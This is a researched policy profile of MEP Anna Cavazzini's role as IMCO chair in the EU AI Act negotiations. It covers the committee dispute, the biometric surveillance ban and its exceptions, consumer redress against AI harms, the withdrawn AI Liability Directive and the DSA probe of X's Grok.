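# Anna Cavazzini on the EU AI Act and consumer protection

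## Cavazzini's career, her powers as committee chair and the contest over who would lead on the AI Act

Anna Cavazzini is a German Green politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. Since October 2020 she has chaired its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which covers product standards, the digital single market and consumers' economic interests. This remit gave IMCO a leading role in Parliament's work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to their risk. IMCO shared the lead with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE).

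Cavazzini chaired one of the two committees that prepared Parliament's position on the Act, but she did not draft it herself. Other members usually spoke on AI for her political group, Greens/EFA. Her own statements, her group's positions and her committee's decisions did not always match.

### From adviser to committee chair

Cavazzini was born in 1982 in Schlüchtern, Hesse. She took a degree in European studies in Chemnitz and then studied international relations in Berlin. After the 2009 European elections she became an adviser to the Green MEP Ska Keller, and she stayed until 2014. She then moved to the German Foreign Office as a consultant on development finance. The ministry seconded her to the United Nations in New York, where she advised Mogens Lykketoft, the president of the General Assembly, in 2015 and 2016. Back in Berlin, she worked on trade policy at Campact, a campaigning organisation.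 In 2017 she moved to Brot für die Welt, a Protestant development charity, where she worked on human rights.

She entered the European Parliament on 2 July 2019 and joined its trade committee. She counts as part of her party's left wing. In 2018 she ran for a place in the party's national leadership and lost to Jamila Schäfer. Her career had focused on trade, development and human rights, with very little work on technology, and chairing IMCO seems to have brought her to digital law.

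The post became vacant when Petra De Sutter, a Belgian Green, left on 1 October 2020 to become deputy prime minister of Belgium, according to the committee secretariat in the European Parliament's *Newsletter* (2020). Two weeks later the Greens/EFA group chose Cavazzini, then in her first term, as its candidate. She was the only one to run, according to Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group chooses Anna Cavazzini to head Committee on Internal Market* (2020). IMCO elected her by acclamation on 26 October 2020, 25 January 2022 and 23 July 2024.

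Agence Europe's *Germany's Anna Cavazzini re-elected as chair of European Parliament's Committee* counts Cavazzini's current term as her third. Committee chairs serve for two and a half years, so it runs to about January 2027. She signs as chair in *Welcome*, a greeting that was still on the committee's website in April 2026. The committee has not yet voted on the next chair, and nothing in the rules on committee elections stops her from standing again.

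As a candidate for chair in 2020, Cavazzini told Greens/EFA that she wanted to involve civil society more and to make IMCO "a place of lively public debate". Once elected, she spoke in Greens/EFA's *Anna Cavazzini elected new Chair of IMCO committee* about closed borders and interrupted supply chains in the pandemic, product safety, repairable goods, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on the duties of online platforms that the Commission was about to propose. In January 2022, in an announcement that IEU Monitoring republished, she named the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which addresses the market power of large platforms, as two of the biggest digital files, and pointed to coming work on the circular economy and consumer protection. She put more emphasis on consumers in the European Parliament's *Anna Cavazzini re-elected Chair of Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee*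 (2024), saying that "Consumer protection is the interface between the EU and its citizens" and that Europe had to make its consumer standards fit for the digital world.

None of these statements mentions artificial intelligence. The omission in January 2022 stands out because IMCO and LIBE began their joint work on the AI Act that afternoon. It probably means little, since election-day statements are short and the two platform laws were much closer to completion.

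### How an EU law is made, and what a chair does

Most EU laws, the AI Act among them, go through the same steps.

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal and sends it to Parliament and to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit.
2. Parliament's President refers the proposal to a committee. The committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts and negotiates Parliament's position, and each other political group may name a shadow rapporteur to follow the law on its behalf.
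3. The committee votes on amendments and adopts a report. Either the full Parliament then votes on that text, or the committee itself decides to open negotiations and the full Parliament has a chance to object.
4. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a common text in trilogues, which are closed meetings.
5. The committee votes on the deal as a whole, then the full Parliament does, and the Council adopts it. The law appears in the EU's Official Journal.

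If Parliament and the Council cannot agree at this first reading, the procedure allows for two more.

Under the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2023), in the edition that applied while the AI Act was in trilogue, the rapporteur prepares the committee's report and presents it to the full chamber. The chair convenes the committee, submits the draft agenda, proposes how to handle each new law and can propose a deadline for the rapporteur's draft. The chair also runs the meetings of the coordinators, one member per political group, who prepare the committee's decisions and share out the reports. IMCO's coordinators share out this work using a points system. In January 2022, for instance, Greens/EFA took an opinion on the deforestation law for one point, while the conservative EPP group took one on a transport regulation for half a point.

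According to Parliament's 2024 announcement, the chair also has authority over voting procedures and rules on whether amendments are admissible. She can therefore influence when a committee votes, in what order and on which texts. Her office does not give her the power to write a clause into a law, and she has one vote, like any other full member.

The announcement describes the chair as presiding over legislative negotiations, which is a little misleading because it could suggest that Cavazzini leads them. Under Rule 74, the rapporteur leads Parliament's negotiating team. The chair presides over the team, or designates a vice-chair to do so, and reports back to the committee with the rapporteur after each trilogue. Cavazzini's office alone therefore does not prove that she presided at any particular trilogue, let alone that she was responsible for a given concession.

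The chair also speaks for the committee when several committees want to lead on the same law. Such contests are common, and the one over the AI Act was unusually large.

### The AI Act's levels of risk

So many committees wanted the AI Act because it regulates AI mainly by use, and those uses reach into almost every field of policy.

The Act prohibits the practices at the top, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them serious harm. It also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. This technology recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database.

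The Act permits high-risk AI systems, subject to strict duties. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, access to education, policing, and asylum and border control. The provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it.

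For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other software, such as spam filters, is subject to no new duties under this scheme. General-purpose models, the large models behind today's chatbots, have separate rules, which were not in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021.

Much of this is product law, and IMCO routinely deals with conformity assessments and market surveillance. But a ban on face recognition by police has little to do with the sale of goods. The Commission's legal basis reflected this mixture, as it based the proposal on the treaty article on the internal market and, for the rules on biometric identification, also on the article on data protection.

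### The contest of 2021

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and on 8 June Parliament announced that it had referred the text to IMCO. Cavazzini's committee had sole responsibility for the law at first, but other committees then claimed a role. The most exact account of their claims is a table that IMCO's coordinators had before them on 25 January 2022. It is attached to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of that day's minutes.

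LIBE asked for the joint committee procedure, Rule 58 at the time, under which two committees lead on one law and vote together. The committees on legal affairs (JURI) and on industry (ITRE) challenged IMCO for the lead. The culture committee (CULT) wanted to be an associated committee under Rule 57. On matters within an associated committee's exclusive competence, the lead committee had to accept its amendments without a vote. On matters of shared competence, the lead committee could reject them, but the associated committee could then put them to the full Parliament.

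Cavazzini answered all the claims in a letter to the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, where the heads of all committees meet, and asked that IMCO keep the lead. The committees negotiated but did not reach an agreement. On 8 October the conference recommended that JURI and IMCO lead the work jointly and that LIBE have only shared competence. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), published six days later, reported that the supposed solution seemed to be reviving the conflict. On 1 December the Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, settled on a different arrangement.

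| Committee | What it wanted | Recommendation, 8 October 2021 | Decision, 1 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | To keep the sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competence | Joint lead with IMCO |
| JURI | The lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
| ITRE | The lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
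| CULT | Associated status | Associated, shared competence | Associated, shared competence |

Cavazzini thus lost on the point she had written about. She wrote the letter as chair, and defending the committee's territory is part of that job. The same table lists letters she wrote over the planned European digital identity, where the roles were reversed. ITRE had the lead and IMCO was the claimant, and after several rounds IMCO gained exclusive competence on accessibility and mutual recognition and a share in the rules on digital wallets. Cavazzini seems not to have publicly explained why she wanted IMCO to lead alone on AI, and her letter doesn't show that she, or Greens/EFA, thought civil liberties a secondary matter in the Act.

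The December decision made a large difference for fundamental rights, at least on paper. LIBE's remit covers the protection of personal data, most forms of discrimination, and police cooperation. Under the October recommendation, IMCO and JURI could have voted down LIBE's amendments on police use of AI, and LIBE would then have had to try again before the full Parliament. As joint lead, LIBE had its own rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, who drafted a single report with IMCO's rapporteur, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. LIBE's members voted on every part of that report, including the parts on product safety. The two committees had to exercise the rights of a lead committee jointly.

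The effect on consumer protection is harder to judge. IMCO kept influence over the whole text, which it might have lost if JURI or ITRE had won outright, but it could no longer decide anything alone. JURI also obtained exclusive competence over some areas of direct interest to consumers, such as transparency requirements and human supervision of AI systems, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022). The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is about as close to classic consumer information as the AI Act gets, and on such matters IMCO and LIBE had to accept JURI's amendments unchanged. JURI is also responsible for civil law, and so for much of the law on compensation. A joint lead of IMCO and JURI might therefore have tied the Act more closely to the question of who pays when AI does damage, though this is guesswork.

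Because a joint procedure has joint chairs, Cavazzini now ran meetings and votes together with LIBE's chair, the Spanish social democrat Juan Fernando López Aguilar.

The dispute also delayed the AI Act. Parliament's rules give committees four weeks from the announcement of a referral to raise a dispute over competence, and give the Conference of Presidents six more to decide it, but the AI Act took twenty-five weeks. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with the case as an example of what should not happen again. Parliament has since rewritten its rules, and the list of contents published by the European Parliament (2025) no longer includes the associated committee procedure but keeps the joint committee procedure as Rule 59. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that the committees fought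 over the lead again when the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in 2025, and ended up with the same pairing.

IMCO and LIBE did not meet on the AI Act until 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission's proposal and a few hours after Cavazzini's re-election. According to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022), members spent two and a half hours putting questions and doubts to Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department that had prepared the law. López Aguilar opened for LIBE at the committees' joint hearing on 21 March, according to the Swedish edition of the European Parliament's minutes (2022). Maria Grapini, a Romanian social democrat and one of Cavazzini's vice-chairs, opened for IMCO instead of Cavazzini.

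## The AI Act negotiations and the ban on biometric surveillance

Cavazzini's fullest known statement on the AI Act dates from 2021, before Parliament had settled which committees would lead work on the Act. She made it at a debate that IMCO and Parliament's special committee on AI held with Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital policy. According to IEU Monitoring, Cavazzini said Europe should avoid fragmented rules that would hold up trade in goods and services, adding that "we want to protect our citizens while doing it". She expected AI to help with climate change, health care and the use of scarce resources. She also asked for human oversight and "tough enforcement to prevent discrimination and potentially disastrous consequences for people's lives".

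She was speaking as chair of a market committee and put the single market first. Her reported remarks do not mention facial recognition, which her group had complained about on the day the Commission published its proposal. Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021) welcomed clear rules but objected that automatic facial recognition would still be legal in public places.

### The campaign for a ban

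When police use remote biometric identification live, cameras film a place such as a station concourse, software turns each face into a set of numbers, and an officer gets an alert when those numbers are close enough to those of a face on a list of wanted people. Opponents call this mass surveillance because even a search for one person means scanning everybody who walks past.

On 15 April 2021, after a draft of the AI Act leaked, 40 MEPs wrote to the Commission to ask for a clear ban. They protested in particular against a clause that would have exempted public authorities acting for public security. Cavazzini did not sign the letter, which was published in Rasmus Andresen's *MEP Letter to the Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Biometric Surveillance* (2021). The signatories included Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, the two Greens who later negotiated the Act for their group,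 as well as Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate who sat with Greens/EFA, and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal.

Her name is also missing from a letter of 4 October 2021, reproduced in Patrick Breyer's *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021). The letter's 25 signatories urged colleagues to keep the call for a ban in a non-binding report on police use of AI.

This is weak evidence about her views. Only 13 of her group's roughly 70 members signed in October, and a committee chair may have reasons to stay out of a campaign about a law her committee is handling. Two more letters went to the Commission that spring. *116 MEPs agree* (2021), from the digital rights network EDRi, describes one that called for red lines on AI. *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), from the Reclaim Your Face campaign, describes the other, which had 35 signatures.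 It is unclear whether Cavazzini signed either.

### The Commission's exceptions

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen answered the 40 members on 10 May 2021, in a reply that Rasmus Andresen also published. She agreed that mass surveillance could deter people from exercising their freedoms, but she thought the technology could help to find missing children or to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The proposal therefore prohibited live identification by police in public places in principle and made three exceptions:

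- searches for specific victims of crime, including missing children
- responses to the threat of a terrorist attack
- the detection and identification of people suspected of serious crimes listed in the EU's law on arrest warrants.

That list covers 32 kinds of offence, including fraud and corruption, and the proposal required that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police would have needed approval from a court or an independent authority, and their use of the systems would have been limited in time and place. The member state would also have had to pass its own law allowing the practice. The proposal did not ban searches of recordings. It classed the systems used for them as high-risk, which meant they had to undergo outside testing before sale and two people had to check each match.

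Under the Commission's text, police looking for a child abducted near a railway station could have compared the faces on live station cameras with photographs of the child and the suspected kidnapper, if national law allowed it and a court had agreed beforehand.

### Parliament's full ban of June 2023

The majority in Parliament for going further took time to form. Dragoș Tudorache, the liberal who drafted Parliament's position for LIBE, at first opposed a ban. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported in 2022 that he had changed his mind and that his group, Renew, had joined the Greens and the social democrats in supporting one. IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*.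 The report prohibited live identification in public places, with no exceptions.

The conservative EPP group then tabled amendments to restore exceptions, and these took up much of the plenary debate on 13 June. The group's main example was child abduction. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, said that 76% of the abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, so police could not do without live cameras. EPP members described the amendments differently. Andreas Schwab spoke of just two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism, while Geoffroy Didier added the arrest of people suspected of any offence punishable by at least three years in prison, which would have covered a great deal of ordinary crime.

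Brando Benifei, who had drafted the report for IMCO, replied that police could still act after a serious crime. The committees' text let them search recordings for the perpetrator, under a judge's control. This answers part of Lenaers's point, since police could search footage within minutes of an abduction if a judge approved it quickly, but it would not help them notice the child walking through a different station an hour later.

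The other dispute was whether exceptions could stay narrow. Breyer argued that they could not, because courts are looking for thousands of people at any given time, and a camera network that searches for all of them would never be switched off. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether he knew that Russian police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the EPP, objected that colleagues kept bringing up China to silence a legitimate debate about security under the rule of law.

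Breyer also said that up to 99% of alerts are false. Even software that is rarely wrong can produce that rate. If 100,000 people pass through a station and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, police get about 100 false alerts. If one wanted person is in the crowd, they get at most one correct alert, so about 99% of alerts are wrong even though the software classified about 99.9% of passers-by correctly. Whether this is a good reason for a ban depends on the search. Officers might gladly check a hundred false alerts to find an abducted child, but doing so every day for a long list of suspects would mean stopping many innocent people.

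Support for a ban crossed the left-right divide. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, wanted to ban both live identification and searches of recordings, while the Estonian liberal Andrus Ansip opposed a complete ban. Five members of Greens/EFA and the chair of LIBE, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, spoke in the debate. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), the full record of the debate, contains no speech or written statement by Cavazzini.

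The EPP's attempt failed the next day, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the trilogues began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. Greens/EFA's press release *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) quotes Lagodinsky calling the bans "a big win for our group", but does not quote Cavazzini.

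### The deal of December 2023

Some of Parliament's negotiators had publicly committed to insisting on a ban. According to Patrick Breyer's website, negotiators from four political groups discussed how far the ban should go at an event with digital rights groups, and several participants promised not to accept a deal without one. Benifei was among the hosts.

According to Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy*, written shortly before the final vote, the group's negotiators pressed for a complete ban on live identification throughout the trilogues but met resistance from member states, which wanted exceptions. The last round ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Accounts differ on whether it lasted 36, 37 or 38 hours. Commissioner Thierry Breton, who gave the highest figure, called it the longest trilogue in the EU's history, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024).

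The outcome is Article 5 of the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text that members adopted the following March. It prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
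- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or of a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery or drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and limit how long the search lasts, what area it covers and whom it targets. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case police may start at once, but they must request approval within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may not take a decision that harms someone based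 on a match alone. Police may use the system only in member states that have passed a law allowing it, and a state may set stricter rules or keep the ban complete.

Article 26 sets looser rules for recordings. Police may use the software to look for a person suspected or convicted of a criminal offence, and they have up to 48 hours to ask for approval. They need no approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect if it is based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Identifying an unknown person in a shop's security footage would usually qualify for this exemption, and it is probably the most common use of such software. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person remain illegal.

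The table shows what each text would have allowed in the case of the abducted child and, for comparison, in that of a suspected fraudster. For live searches, "yes" assumes a national law and the approval of a court or independent authority.

| What police want to do | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the child on live cameras | Yes | No | Yes |
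| Look for the suspected kidnapper on live cameras | Yes | No | Yes |
| Look for a suspected fraudster on live cameras | Yes, if the maximum sentence is three years or more | No | No |
| Search recordings for a suspect | Yes, under the duties for high-risk systems | Only for certain serious crimes, with a judge's permission | Yes, for any criminal offence, usually with approval |

### The votes of 2024

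IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Cavazzini described the result as "an overwhelming majority" (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The phrase describes the count accurately but gives no opinion of the deal.

Parliament held its last debate on 12 March. Benifei opened it by listing the practices that Europe would now ban, such as emotion recognition at work and predicting whether individuals will commit crimes. He left out live facial recognition, which had taken up much of his speech the previous June. The next day Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024).

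It is unclear how Cavazzini voted that day or what she thought of the exceptions. Her group's position is not enough to infer either, because Breyer belonged to the same group and attacked the text.

### How much of the ban survived

Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky defended the Act in a press release from Greens/EFA (2024) on the day of the vote. Van Sparrentak called the Act a historic milestone that would protect people against discrimination and surveillance. Lagodinsky conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust" but said the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal.

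The Act's text mostly supports Lagodinsky. Its list of crimes is half as long as the Commission's and no longer includes fraud or corruption. The Commission's proposal had no 24-hour deadline and no special rules for police searches of recordings. It required providers to register such systems in an EU database, but the Act also makes registration a condition of live use by police. In one respect, the Act is more permissive than the proposal. The Commission would have allowed live searches to prevent an imminent terrorist attack, while the Act requires only that the attack be foreseeable. Police could argue that an attack is foreseeable at many large public events.

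Critics compared the deal with Parliament's full ban of June 2023. In Amnesty International's *EU*, its adviser Mher Hakobyan said that the EU institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance in the 27 EU Member States". This overstates what the law does. The Act does not authorise any police force to use live identification, and data protection law and fundamental rights still apply to a state that wants to use it. But Hakobyan was right that Parliament had given up the full ban. The final text also falls short of the position Hahn took in the June 2023 plenary, that biometric surveillance of public places had no business in the European Union.

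Patrick Breyer made a more specific charge in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. He said that the announced limit to serious crimes had disappeared in the last stage of the negotiations. He was right about searches of recordings but wrong about live identification, which is still limited to a list of crimes. In February 2024 Baccini still reported that police could search recordings only for people suspected or convicted of a serious crime, but Article 26 requires only a criminal offence. Greens/EFA confirmed and regretted the loss of the limit. Parliament's negotiators got much less on recordings than they had asked for, and this part of the deal received far less attention than the rules on live cameras.

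It is unclear whether a ban with exceptions limits biometric surveillance or legitimises it. The Greens/EFA group itself reported a fear that governments would treat the conditions for exceptions as a guide to introducing the technology. It also pointed out that in 2021 alone, courts issued European arrest warrants for more than 6,000 people suspected of the crimes covered by the exceptions. If police could put all of them on one list, a "targeted" search would closely resemble permanent scanning. The Act requires a court to find each use necessary and proportionate, so the strength of this safeguard depends heavily on how strict national judges are. The group promised to oppose any national law allowing live identification and said that opponents should challenge such a law in court.

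On the day of the European Parliament's vote, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, wrote to the members of the German parliament. Its *Offener Brief* (2024) warned that the wide exceptions encouraged governments to expand surveillance and called for a ban on remote biometric identification. Each state's freedom to choose makes such campaigns possible, but it also means that people's protection from police cameras varies from one country to the next. This does not fit well with the shared rulebook that Cavazzini had asked for in 2021, though she had been talking mainly about trade, and the companies that sell these systems do face common rules.

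In early 2024, Greens/EFA wrote that no member state yet had a law introducing live facial recognition. That has begun to change. In the summer of 2025, police in Hesse used live identification around Frankfurt's railway station, which a paper in the Bundestag's records compares to a dam breaking. In July 2026, facial recognition was again in dispute as the Italian government pushed ahead with a decree to implement the AI Act. Asked about it, a Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Act contained "a clear prohibition" with strictly limited exceptions, according to Eunews (2026).

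## Consumers' redress against AI harms and the accountability of platforms

The AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do before an AI system harms anyone. People who have already been harmed need a way to complain, obtain an explanation or win compensation. Most of their rights to redress come from other EU laws, several of which IMCO worked on while Cavazzini was chair.

Cavazzini has said more about enforcement by public authorities than about redress. Her clearest statement on digital consumer protection is the European Parliament's *Statement by Internal Market Chair Anna Cavazzini on the Consumer Agenda 2025-2030* (2025), which responded to the Commission's consumer policy plan. She said, "We must reduce the massive power imbalance between consumers and dominant big tech", and welcomed the planned Digital Fairness Act as a way to protect people from addictive design and manipulation.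 She also asked for an EU market surveillance authority and a reform of the rules on how national consumer authorities work together, but did not mention AI, compensation or lawsuits.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of €20,000 over five years at 5% interest. The bank's AI system wrongly rates her as a bad risk, perhaps because its developer trained it on poor data about people like her, and the bank turns her down. Another lender offers her the same loan at 9%. She pays about €38 more each month, or roughly €2,260 over five years. Few people would hire a lawyer over that sum, let alone an expert on machine learning.

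A consumer can start by complaining to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the AI Act gives this right to anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act. For a bank, the authority is usually the national financial supervisor. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the consumer to a decision on the case or to compensation.

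A consumer who is refused credit can also ask the bank why. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, played in a decision that seriously affects them. The AI omnibus has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, and it is unclear how much a bank must explain under Article 86 in the meantime. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right.

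For loans, consumers can rely on the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, on which IMCO led under Cavazzini and which has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, she can demand that a human explain the assessment, hear her side and review the decision. Consumers can also use data protection law, under which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on a case from Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be told how the system had actually used the data, and that handing over a complex formula was not enough. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result.

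A human review may help the woman in the example more than any lawsuit, since it could get her the cheaper loan. But if she has already signed with the other lender, she will want her €2,260 back.

Collective actions make it cheaper to go to court. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, consumer organisations approved by a member state can sue a company on behalf of many people to stop a practice or win compensation, including for breaches of the AI Act. If the same scoring error cost 10,000 borrowers €2,260 each, the case would be worth €22.6 million. The organisation would still have to prove that the bank or the developer was liable under national law, and those two companies hold most of the evidence.

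The new Product Liability Directive makes claims much easier to prove, but only for certain kinds of damage. IMCO led on it jointly with the legal affairs committee (JURI). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

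The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. According to the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The woman could use these rules against the manufacturer if a faulty AI-controlled heater burned down her house, but not over the loan. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, a law firm's case for separate AI rules, also argues that product liability and product safety law deal poorly with bias, discrimination and opacity.

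### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such lawsuits easier. Parliament had asked for more. In 2020 it had called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, meaning that they would pay for damage even if they had done nothing wrong, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission kept the requirement of fault and changed the rules of evidence instead. In the case of the loan, they would have worked like this:

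1. The woman asks the bank or the developer for evidence about the scoring system, such as its technical documentation or records of its training data.
2. If they refuse, she asks a court to order disclosure. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
3. If the company disobeys the order, the court presumes that it broke the duty in question. The company can try to disprove this.
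4. Suppose the documents show that the developer neglected the AI Act's rules on data quality. If this probably influenced her score, and the score led to her loss, the court presumes that the developer's fault caused the wrong score. The developer can try to disprove this too.

The presumption in the last step matters because a scoring model may combine hundreds of factors, and even an expert may be unable to prove that better data would have changed the score.

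The proposed directive would have given her a much better chance of proving what went wrong, but she might still not have recovered the €2,260. It left national law to decide which losses deserve compensation, and some countries, including Germany, compensate purely financial loss from negligence only in limited cases.

### How the proposal died

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the directive because it expected "no foreseeable agreement". It said the proposal could survive if Parliament and the Council committed to working intensively on it over the following year. Kroet reports in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that IMCO's coordinators voted a week after the announcement to keep working on it.

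Three months later, on 20 May, the full committee adopted an opinion rejecting the proposal outright. The vote was 32 to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. Keeping the file on the agenda had not committed anyone to supporting the proposal. IMCO's rapporteur for the opinion, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, had already called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in his January draft, before the Commission announced its plan.

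It is unclear how Cavazzini voted, and she does not seem to have taken a public position on the directive. The day after the vote, in the European Parliament's *Statement by Internal Market Chair Anna Cavazzini on the Single Market Strategy*, she welcomed the Commission's new single market strategy with the words "One rule replaces 27". Supporters of the directive made much the same argument, but she was talking about the single market in general.

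Members of her group did defend the proposal. Kim van Sparrentak told IMCO in February that it was meant to protect people and small businesses, not "to bully companies". Sergey Lagodinsky told JURI in April that the Commission's reasons puzzled him, Kroet reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*.

The conservative EPP was also divided. Axel Voss, who was drafting Parliament's position in JURI, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and said a true digital single market needed liability rules. His party colleague Andreas Schwab wanted to see how the AI Act worked first and revisit the question in two years. Brando Benifei, IMCO's negotiator on the AI Act, argued that common rules would give companies a level playing field and consumers clarity. He and Voss then wrote a joint letter warning of fragmented law and weaker protection, according to MLex's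 *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave JURI two reasons for the withdrawal: the EU should fully apply the AI Act before proposing new rules, and a directive would not have produced uniform law because each member state would have implemented it differently. She was right about directives, but that is a reason to write a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. In September 2024, a study by Parliament's research service had already recommended turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software in general.

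The liberal Svenja Hahn made the stronger case against the directive, arguing that product liability law and national law already gave consumers enough ways to claim. The technology industry agreed, at least about product liability. Hahn is mostly right about physical injuries, because the new Product Liability Directive contains very similar rules on disclosure and presumptions. For discrimination and financial loss, she is right only in that people may sue. They have to rely on whatever evidence they can get, and an explanation of a credit decision falls far short of the documentation needed to prove that a developer was at fault.

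The *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), sent by the European consumer organisation BEUC with groups such as Article 19 and Mozilla, urged the Commission to start work on new liability rules to fill these gaps. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October 2025, before JURI could hold the vote it had planned for January 2026. IMCO's opinion probably did not decide the matter, since it did not bind JURI and the Commission had already announced its plan to withdraw. But the opinion made it much harder to argue that Parliament wanted to save the proposal.

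### Platforms and the Grok affair

For the largest online platforms, the EU relies more on supervision by the Commission than on lawsuits. The Digital Services Act provides the basis for this supervision, and IMCO led Parliament's work on it. The Commission proposed the act in December 2020, two months after Cavazzini became IMCO's chair, and the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose drafted and negotiated Parliament's position.

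Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the risks their services and algorithms create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's mental health. Platforms must also assess these risks before launching any function likely to change them seriously. They must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, for example by testing and changing the algorithm that selects what users see. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine the platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

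The Grok affair tested these duties on generative AI. Around the turn of 2026, people on the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before offering them in the EU. It also extended an older investigation to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. IMCO held its own hearing that day, though it is unclear what Cavazzini said there. Lawmakers later added a ban on such "nudifier" systems to the AI Act.

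Supervision has a clear advantage over individual lawsuits here. The Commission can fine X for launching the function without a proper assessment, and it does not have to prove who made each image or what harm it did to the person shown. But the fine goes to the EU budget. A woman whose picture Grok altered can complain to a national authority. Under Article 54 of the DSA, users can also claim compensation for damage from a platform's breach, but they have to do so under EU and national law, with many of the same problems of proof as in the case of the loan.

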